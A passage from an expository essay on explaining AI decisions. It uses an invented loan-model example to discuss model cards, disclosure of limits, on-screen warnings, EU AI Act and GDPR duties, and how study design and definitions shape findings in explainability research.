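| Letter to the applicant | "We assessed your application with the help of an automated system." | Any sign that the system makes mistakes |

Nothing in the table is false, and each writer may have had a reason for the change. Whoever wrote the documentation might have hesitated to publish a percentage based on only 100 loans, since the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 74%. But "may be lower" is too weak, because even the top of that range is well below the 90% for employees. The lender's manager may have thought of self-employed people as "unusual cases", although they make up one in five applicants. The designer of the screen needed one sentence that would fit every application.

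An officer who had read the test report would know to check the model's refusals of self-employed people, but one who had seen only the sentence on the screen would have no reason to single out those files.

Rewording can also exaggerate a limit. If the guide stated that the model "does not work for self-employed people", officers might ignore its approvals too, even though 40 of the 50 approvals in the test were right.

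### Model cards and system cards

Developers often publish their documentation as a model card, a short document in a standard format. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Its nine sections cover basic facts about the model, its intended use, the groups and conditions that may affect its results, the performance measures, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical issues, and any warnings or advice. The proposal came with two finished cards, one for a smile detector and one for a toxic-language detector, as *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes.

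Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, so that readers could judge how fair a model was likely to be and whether it suited a particular setting. On a card for the loan model, the 65% would appear next to the 90% under results. A recommendation to check refusals of self-employed people by hand would go under warnings and advice.

The intended readers of model cards include developers, policy makers and people choosing between models. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) mentions a concern that the cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model's outputs affect. For example, a refused loan applicant would have to know which model the lender uses before he could look for its card.

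A system card covers a whole product, which can include several models, the filters around them and the people who check the results. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their language models. For the loan software, a system card would describe the 60-point threshold and the officer's review as well as the model. The model alone is correct for 65 of every 100 self-employed people. If officers caught half of its 35 mistakes and made no new ones, the whole system would be correct for 82 or 83, which is the figure that matters to the applicant.

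### How often developers disclose limits

Many developers leave limits out of their documentation. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 models that developers had shared on the website Hugging Face by October 2022. Only 32,111 of the models (43%) had a model card, although these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 17.4% had a section on limitations, which means that about 7% of all the models had one. By comparison, 74.3% of the cards had a section on training and 15.4% had one on evaluation.

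More popular models had better documentation. Of the model cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. Liang and colleagues found the sections by searching for keywords, so they may have missed limits that a developer mentioned elsewhere on the card. They also counted every section they found, however vague it was.

Many of the limitations sections contained only general remarks. Among the top 100 cards, 89.2% of these sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was "not intended for production". Across all the cards, 30.1% of the limitations sections discussed limits of the data and 27.2% discussed limits of the model. Evaluation sections tended to give one result for the whole test set. For the loan model, that would show the overall 85% but not the 65% for part of the set.

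Developers may leave limits out because they are hard to describe. Liang and colleagues cite a Hugging Face study in which the company's users found the sections on limitations and uses the hardest parts of a model card to write. But one of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, took an average of only 40 minutes each to write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models whose cards didn't change. This gives developers a reason to write cards, but downloads don't show whether users became better at avoiding the models' mistakes.

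*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a newer check of 100 cards from the same website. More than 90% included evaluation metrics, roughly 60% described out-of-scope uses, and about 20% covered interpretability. Liang and colleagues' figure for evaluation was so much lower that the two projects probably chose cards differently and counted different things, so the figures don't establish that documentation has improved. A description of out-of-scope uses would not necessarily help the lender, because the software company could rule out using its model for mortgages without mentioning self-employed people.

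### Warnings on the screen

Many chatbots show a permanent reminder to check their answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested such a reminder with about 400 crowdworkers in the United States. Each participant answered two logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was deliberately wrong.

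One group saw the advice alone. Another saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information because the model might not have full information about their situation. A third saw the advice with the words the model was less certain of marked in red and pink. A fourth read the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out what it supported.

The table gives the results for the logic questions, leaving out cases where participants had already chosen the answer that the model recommended.

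| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Advice with uncertain words marked | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The ratio is the rate at which people followed correct advice divided by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. The disclaimer was the only intervention that significantly improved it (p = 0.04). The other two interventions led people to reject significantly more wrong advice, but people in those groups also seemed to follow less of the correct advice.

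This is weak evidence in favour of disclaimers. The experiment included twelve comparisons of this ratio, so one p-value of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The accuracy of participants' final answers did not differ significantly between the groups. With the jars, no intervention improved the ratio, and people who saw the disclaimer simply moved their estimates less towards the advice.

The same disclaimer appeared under correct and incorrect advice, so people couldn't use it to tell them apart. At most, it could prompt them to check. People can check the answer to a logic question by rereading the argument, but they have few ways to check an estimate based on a photograph of a jar. That may be why the disclaimer helped with only one of the tasks, although the experiment didn't test this.

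The coloured words gave more specific information, but they were easy to misunderstand. They showed the model's uncertainty about its next word, which is different from its uncertainty about the answer. A model can give similar probabilities to "therefore" and "so" in an argument that would reach the same answer with either word. Participants learned what the colours meant but not how the researchers had calculated them. They rated the coloured advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain version.

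People were also poor at noticing their mistakes. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected advice than when they had chosen correctly. The disclaimer group did better in one respect, as those who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong.

Half of the participants finished within ten minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone sees the same sentence every day. Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which a similar reminder reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance, but they expect people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes. Among other remedies, they mention showing it only where mistakes are particularly common. The lender could do this by putting a warning on the files of self-employed applicants, but whoever designs the screen would need to know about the 65%.

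### Official definitions

Standards bodies, legislators and courts have also decided what people should be told about a system. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Phillips, Hahn and colleagues' *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which is guidance rather than law. In the European Union, the relevant provisions of the AI Act are *Article 13* and *Article 86*, which the European Commission publishes in their amended form. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to information about automated decisions, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

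| Text | Content | Presentation | Limits | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's four principles | Accurate evidence or reasons for the system's output or process | Understandable to the intended recipient | The system should recognise cases it cannot handle reliably | Whoever the explanation is for |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for use, including the system's purpose, accuracy, risks and human oversight | Concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible | Included, with results for specific groups "when appropriate" | The organisation using the system |
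| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | "Clear and meaningful" | Not mentioned | The person affected |
| Court of Justice, case C-203/22 | How the system actually used the person's data to reach a result | Concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible | Not mentioned | The person affected |

### NIST's separate principle for limits

Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". The process includes documentation and information about the data, so a model card could count as part of an explanation. Their definition is deliberately broad and doesn't require an explanation to be correct or intelligible. Two further principles require it to be "meaningful", or understandable to the people it is for, and to have "explanation accuracy", another name for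 faithfulness.

Under the fourth principle, "knowledge limits", a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies birds. If shown a picture of an apple, it should report that it can't find a bird instead of naming a species. The principle concerns what the system does, but in the caption of their diagram they describe knowledge limits as a property of explanations, so it is unclear whether stating a limit is part of explaining.

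The loan model's limit is harder to detect than an apple. Self-employed people are within the model's intended use, since its developer trained and tested it on them. The model might also be 80% confident about these applicants but right only 65% of the time. A system that used its own confidence to detect its limits would then miss this one. The software company would have to program a warning based on the test results, or describe the problem in the documentation.

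### What the software company owes the lender

Article 13 applies to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The provider, here the software company, must give the deployer, here the lender, instructions for use. If the lender had developed the model itself, it would be both provider and deployer.

The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also give its performance for specific groups "when appropriate". A provider might argue that a separate figure for self-employed people isn't appropriate because the test included only 100 of them. But the duty to describe circumstances that could affect accuracy has no such qualification. The model's overall accuracy would fall if more applicants were self-employed, so the provider would arguably have to mention this even if it left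 out the separate figure.

Article 13 lists a system's accuracy separately from information that helps to explain its output, so a list of feature contributions would not replace a statement of limits.

The software company does not have to comply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for this category of system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems that are products under other EU safety laws, or safety components of such products, have until 2 August 2028.

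The instructions go to the lender, and Article 13 does not require the lender to give the 65% figure to its officers. The Act's separate duty on AI literacy covers staff who use these systems, but the same amendment weakened it. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure sufficient literacy, but now they have to take measures to support its development and do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

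### What the lender owes the applicant

The Court of Justice's case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to judge her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

An expert for the court in Vienna thought the agency should disclose the data it had used to score the woman, the mathematical formula, and the value she had received for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that the woman could check this information.

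The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even if the system is complex, the person must receive an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data that lets her understand which data the system used. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

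The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The Court also required the explanation to be intelligible, so a company can't meet its obligation with correct content alone. It suggested that the court in Vienna could accept information about how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual. If the lender were in the EU, it might be enough to tell the applicant with $14,000 of debt that she would have got the loan if she had owed $4,000.

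The judgment concerns reasons and does not mention error rates. However, the Court based the right to an explanation on its purpose, which is to let people give their point of view and contest a decision. Half of the model's refusals of self-employed people in the test were wrong, and knowing this would give the man a strong argument for a manual check. The Court's reasoning could therefore support telling him, but the judgment doesn't establish that he has a right to know. The law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when the amended AI Act took effect.

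The right in this case covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer bases the decision on the model's score, Article 86 may apply instead. A person can use Article 86 if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

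The July 2026 amendment postponed the sections of the Act that contain Article 13. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act took effect. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying credit systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much an applicant can demand before then.

Article 86 also doesn't define a "meaningful" explanation. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A lender could take a narrower view and tell the self-employed man only that the model contributed to the decision and that his income was too low. He could dispute the income figure, but he would not know that half the refusals of people like him in the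 developer's test were wrong.

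## How the definition shapes what a study can show

Suppose the lender builds a new screen to help its officers catch more of the model's mistakes. The old screen explained each score in a sentence. The new one has a bar chart of the contributions and a warning about self-employed applicants. The lender gives each screen to half of its officers, and those with the new one follow the model's wrong advice less often. A manager who thinks of the explanation as the chart concludes that charts help, while one who counts everything on the screen concludes only that the new screen is better than the old one.

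### Several changes at once

The result of such a study depends on at least four things:

*Y* = *f*(*C*, *P*, *S*, *U*)

*Y* is the outcome, such as the share of wrong advice that people follow. *C* is the content of the explanation, *P* its presentation, *S* the statement of limits and *U* the users. (On the broad definition *S* belongs to the content, but it has its own letter here because researchers often treat it as background.)

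Random assignment takes care of *U*, because on average it puts the same mix of people in both groups. It does nothing about the other three. If the screens differ in content, presentation and warning, the study measures

*f*(*C*₂, *P*₂, *S*₂, *U*) − *f*(*C*₁, *P*₁, *S*₁, *U*)

and any division of this difference among the three is a guess, because nobody saw the new chart without the warning or the old sentence with it. Statisticians call this confounding.

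*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether text from a language model helps people understand visual explanations in seven scenarios. The text raised perceived understanding in all seven. But each scenario used only one explanation method, so the study cannot separate the effect of a method from the effect of its scenario, a limitation stated in the paper. If the text had helped most with one kind of chart, the reason could have been the chart or the scenario. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between having the text and not having it, because that comparison was made within every scenario.

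### The missing cells

The lender could test all four combinations of format and warning. The table gives invented figures for the share of wrong advice that officers follow.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 40% | 30% |
| Chart | 50% | 30% |

The lender's original study compared only text without a warning, where officers followed 40% of the wrong advice, and a chart with a warning, where they followed 30%. This made charts look 10 points better. The full table shows that without the warning, charts do harm, as officers follow 10 points more wrong advice with a chart than with text. With the warning, the format makes no difference.

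A study with all the combinations is called factorial, and its usual summary consists of two main effects and an interaction. A main effect is the average effect of one change across both versions of the other:

- Chart instead of text: (50 + 30)/2 − (40 + 30)/2 = +5 points
- Warning instead of none: (30 + 30)/2 − (40 + 50)/2 = −15 points

The interaction is the amount by which the warning changes the effect of the chart:

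(30 − 30) − (50 − 40) = −10 points

Adding a chart raises the share of wrong advice that officers follow by 10 points when there is no warning, but has no effect when there is one. The main effect of charts is the average of the two, 5 points, which describes neither situation. A lender that always shows the warning should expect no effect from charts.

The table also shows why there is no correct way to divide the original 10-point gain between the chart and the warning. Adding the chart first worsens the result by 10 points, and adding the warning then improves it by 20. Adding the warning first improves the result by 10 points, and adding the chart then changes nothing. Both orders end at 30%, but the effect attributed to the chart depends on the order.

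A practical reason for leaving cells out is that detecting the interaction takes many more participants. If each officer judged one piece of wrong advice, a study would need about 385 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 50% at the usual significance level. Detecting the interaction would take about 715 people in each of four groups, or nearly 2,900 altogether. Asking each person about many cases reduces these numbers, but the interaction still requires the most data.

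### What a scripted system can establish

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, researchers write the explanations themselves. This makes a factorial design much easier because they can put the same facts in every condition and have the system make the same mistakes for everyone. Such a study can establish that officers follow more wrong advice when they see contributions in a chart than when they read the same contributions as text. The finding would apply to any method that produced the same display for the same cases.

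The study can't establish how often a real method would produce that display. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiments, the scripted AI's mistakes were often visible in its explanations. For instance, it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, so anyone who compared its list of ingredients with the photograph could notice the error. A real method might list the right ingredients beside a wrong answer.

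Suppose, again with invented figures, that officers catch 60% of the mistakes that an explanation makes visible and 10% of the others. In a scripted study where every mistake is visible, they catch 60%. If a real method reveals only one mistake in five, they catch 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. The scripted study would correctly measure how people use an explanation that reveals a mistake, but it would overstate the share of mistakes they catch with the real method by a factor of three.

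The narrowest definition excludes scripted explanations, so using it means discarding a sound result about presentation. Under the broad definition, readers may mistake the result for evidence in favor of the explanation method that the script imitates. Researchers can avoid both errors by stating that they tested a display rather than the method.

### Predicting the AI or making the decision

The choice of task can change a result as much as the choice of display. The table compares two tasks from Buçinca and colleagues, a proxy task in which participants predicted the AI's answer and a task in which they made real decisions about meals.

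| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Trust with similar meals, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredients, out of 5 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Preferred explanation | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy on the AI's mistakes, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy on the AI's mistakes, ingredients | 41% | 48% |

A designer who relied on the proxy task would have found no difference in accuracy and chosen explanations that showed similar meals, because people liked them. Ratings from the real task would have led the designer to choose explanations that showed ingredients, even though people missed more of the AI's mistakes with them. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

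They attribute the change in preferences to the closer attention that the proxy task requires. As some further evidence, 8 of 11 people who made the real decisions while thinking aloud preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as people in the proxy task did, perhaps because having to talk also made them pay attention. But the two tasks also differed in the information they gave. People predicting the AI's answer knew the meal's true fat content and saw explanations without a recommendation, while people judging the meal saw the recommendation but didn't know its true fat content. The experiments show that results from one task may not carry over to the other, but they don't show that attention is the reason.

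Other researchers defend proxy tasks. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) recommends tasks in which doing well indicates that the explanation gave useful information, and compares methods by how well they help people judge whether an AI's decision is right. Judging decisions is closer to a loan officer's job than predicting the AI's output, because an officer who could predict every score might still not know which scores were wrong.

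Later studies support the warning about ratings. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared several versions of Shapley values, the family of feature contributions that includes SHAP. The versions differ in details such as the baseline used to measure a contribution. None reliably improved analysts' accuracy, but some were clearer than others, and some raised analysts' confidence compared with no explanation. A paper that reported only "Shapley explanations" would hide these differences.

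In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) showed 136 people an AI's answers to questions about a text. The answers came with no explanation or with explanations from people, ChatGPT or one of two saliency methods. People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse. Integrated gradients, one of the saliency methods, was rated lowest for helpfulness and trust. People did best with it on average, but performance did not differ significantly across the conditions. Distrust helped because the AI was right only half the time, and it would probably have hurt performance if the AI had been right 95% of the time.

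Ratings and performance can agree or conflict depending on how researchers measure performance. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), people preferred explanations in language to decision trees and maps of important features, and they performed better with language than with the maps. But decision trees, which they liked least, led to the fewest mistakes in a row.

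### Testing the parts or the whole

Sokol and Vogt argue for testing the components of an explanation system separately, as software engineers do. Engineers test each piece of a program alone, then groups of pieces, then the whole program, and finally whether it meets its users' needs. The strongest reason to test explanations this way is that a study of the whole system can't show which part succeeded or failed. Suppose the new screen reduces the officers' mistakes. The warning alone might have caused the improvement, even if the contributions shown on the screen are incorrect. The lender would then keep showing false reasons to officers who find them convincing.

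The best argument for testing the whole is that people use the parts together, and the effects of the parts may not add up. In the invented table, the chart alone raises the 40% to 50%, and the warning alone lowers it to 30%. Adding the two effects would give 40%, but the result for both together is 30%, which testing each part separately could not have revealed. Buçinca and colleagues make the related argument that researchers want people and AI to make good decisions together, so they should measure those decisions.

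Suh and colleagues compare explanations to drugs, which a company has to test on patients even if it understands the biology and has good results in mice. In their view, an explanation that nobody has tested on people may never have conveyed anything to anyone.

Both sides want tests of whole systems in realistic settings, but they disagree about when a new method needs a user study. Sokol and Vogt think that a new algorithm for an established type of explanation, such as counterfactuals, needs only computational tests, because earlier studies have tested that type on people. Suh and colleagues would count a paper that followed this advice as having no human validation.

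The loan applicant's case supports Suh and colleagues on this point. One counterfactual algorithm might return "find a guarantor" and another "reduce your debts to $4,000". Both explanations are correct and of the same type, but a study in which people understood one would not show that they could use the other. Sokol and Vogt could reply that a computational test can check whether a change is feasible, but somebody must first find out what is feasible for applicants like her.

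*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) connects the two kinds of test. It defines an explanation's behavioural value as people's average accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it, and compares this with its potential value, which is the value it could have if people used it well. If the potential value is near zero, the content is at fault and a better chart won't help. If the potential value is high but the behavioural value is low, the explanation contains useful information that people aren't using, so the presentation is worth changing. In its reanalysis of two earlier studies, effective use of the explanations could have improved accuracy by roughly 10% and 15% over the AI's prediction alone.

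Researchers mostly test isolated ideas. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) classes 69% of the studies in its sample as driven by a concept, such as a new type of explanation, and 7% as driven by a particular field of application. The concept-driven studies control conditions better but often use invented tasks and participants who would never use the system. In the application-driven studies, participants use a complete application with explanations built in.

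### One paper in five or one in 150

How researchers define an explanation also affects how many studies they find. Nauta and colleagues found one in five and Suh and colleagues found 0.7%, largely because the two teams counted different things.

| | Nauta and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where they looked | Twelve leading computer-science conferences, 2014–2020 | A large database of articles and preprints from about a decade |
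| Papers they divided by | 312 that introduced an explanation method | 18,254 with explainability keywords |
| How they found studies with people | By classifying the papers | By searching titles and abstracts, then reading 253 papers |
| Share | About 20% | 0.7% |

Suh and colleagues' search required "human" or "user" to come almost directly before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". Neither "user study" nor "participants" matches. The abstract of the paper on meals mentions "two online experiments" and a "think-aloud study", so the search would apparently have missed it, although nearly 300 people took part. The search would apparently also have missed Pafla and colleagues' "human-participant study". Both papers contain the abbreviation "XAI", which would have put them among the 18,254.

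Suh and colleagues found a study with people in 54% of the 237 relevant papers they read. For the overall share to reach one in five, about 3,500 of the 18,001 papers they did not read (just under 20%) would also have to contain one, and nobody has checked whether they do. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine studies for every one they found, the overall share would be only 7%.

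Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a study. Suh and colleagues looked for experiments that tested the method a paper proposed. A paper with scripted explanations proposes no method, so only a reviewer using the broad definition would include it. The count also depends on the standard of evidence. According to *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation*, a review by Anjomshoae and colleagues found a thorough evaluation in 9% of papers and an informal user study in another 59%, so the share of papers counted as evaluated rises from 9% to 68% if informal studies are included.

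### Whether explanations help

The definition similarly affects reviews of whether explanations improve decisions, because it determines what people given explanations are compared with. In the study of meals, people who saw a recommendation with an explanation scored 28 points higher than people working alone, 6 points higher than people who saw only the recommendation, and 1 point lower than the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

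Visser and colleagues include the prediction in their definition of an explanation, so a study that uses their definition could attribute all 28 points to the explanation. Only 6 points would be attributed to it under a narrow definition that excludes the prediction. Comparison with a control group that receives a placebic explanation might reduce the 6 points further.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), combined the results of earlier experiments. People performed better with AI support and explanations than without AI, but Schemmer and colleagues found no effect from adding explanations to the AI's predictions. According to Rogha's review *Explain To Decide* (2023), their sample was 44 studies from only nine papers.

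A newer meta-analysis, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), also found that people perform better with explained AI than with no support, but it found a small gain over AI without explanations. The two meta-analyses mostly agree when the baselines match, though their summaries may seem to conflict. Both find a benefit when the comparison includes the AI's advice, and little or none when it isolates the explanation. A review of a small set of papers can also miss a small effect.

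Haag found that the type of explanation made no significant difference, while a study's risk of bias was related to the size of its effect. But a type such as "feature contributions" includes charts and sentences, with and without warnings, and opposite effects within a type can cancel out. The finding about types therefore doesn't show that all explanations are equally good.

Baselines explain only some of the disagreements between studies. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested experts on real tasks, comparing AI support with heatmaps to the same kind of support without explanations. In a factory setting, the heatmaps cut the median error rate to a fifth of the rate without them. By contrast, *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found that the maps quite commonly had no effect or even worsened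 performance. Benefits were rarer in tasks about the image than in tasks about the AI. This matches the contrast between real decisions and proxy tasks, and it means a review with many tasks about the AI will probably be more favourable to saliency maps.

Other researchers use the strictest baseline, the better of the person alone and the AI alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together. It adds that researchers still know little about when and why the combination does better than either alone. An explanation could improve on advice given without one and still fall short of this baseline, as happened with the meals.

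### What a study has to report

Another team should be able to rebuild the explanation from the published paper and its appendices. For that, it needs to know:

- which model produced the predictions and how accurate it was, or that researchers scripted them, and how they chose the mistakes;
- the explanation method with its version and settings, or the language model with its prompt and its saved answers;
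- the full content for every case, including anything the researchers rounded or left out;
- pictures of each screen, or the working software, and a record of what each participant opened or asked;
- the exact wording of everything participants read or heard about the system, from the recruitment text to the feedback, with who said it and when;
- what the control group saw;
- who the participants were and what they had to do.

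Some papers omit even basic facts about their studies. Suh and colleagues found 128 papers that included a study with people, and 13 of them did not state how many people took part.

Buçinca and colleagues report their study in more detail than most. Their paper gives the sentences that introduced each explanation, the AI's accuracy, the position of its mistakes in the proxy task and the wording of the questions, so a reader could rebuild most of the screens. But the paper says only that the introduction included "brief information about the study" and a consent form. It does not state whether participants knew that the AI could be wrong, which could have affected how closely they checked the ingredients it listed.

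The report of the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar on evaluation, edited by Stumpf and colleagues, uses a study on classifying tumours to illustrate what researchers should tell participants. It advises them to describe the problem, the AI, the explanations and the task. They should also mention that the AI is well trained but can make mistakes, so that participants don't lose trust after the first error. The report leaves open whether to tell participants the AI's real accuracy or a fixed figure such as 95%. It also recommends three mistakes in 20 images, an accuracy of 85%, so participants who had been told "95%" would expect one mistake but could see three.

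Under this advice, statements about the system count as part of the study's design, but the report includes no recommendation that researchers publish the wording of those statements. This omission is strange because the seminar was about reusable experiments, and one speaker, Nava Tintarev, remarked that the field has few replications. Sokol and Vogt come closer by calling for researchers to document the set-up and results of each test so that others can reuse the components, but they do not mention instructions either.

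The instructions given to participants would fit in a page or two of an appendix. Without them, readers comparing two studies of charts with contradictory results might never learn that only one team had warned its participants.
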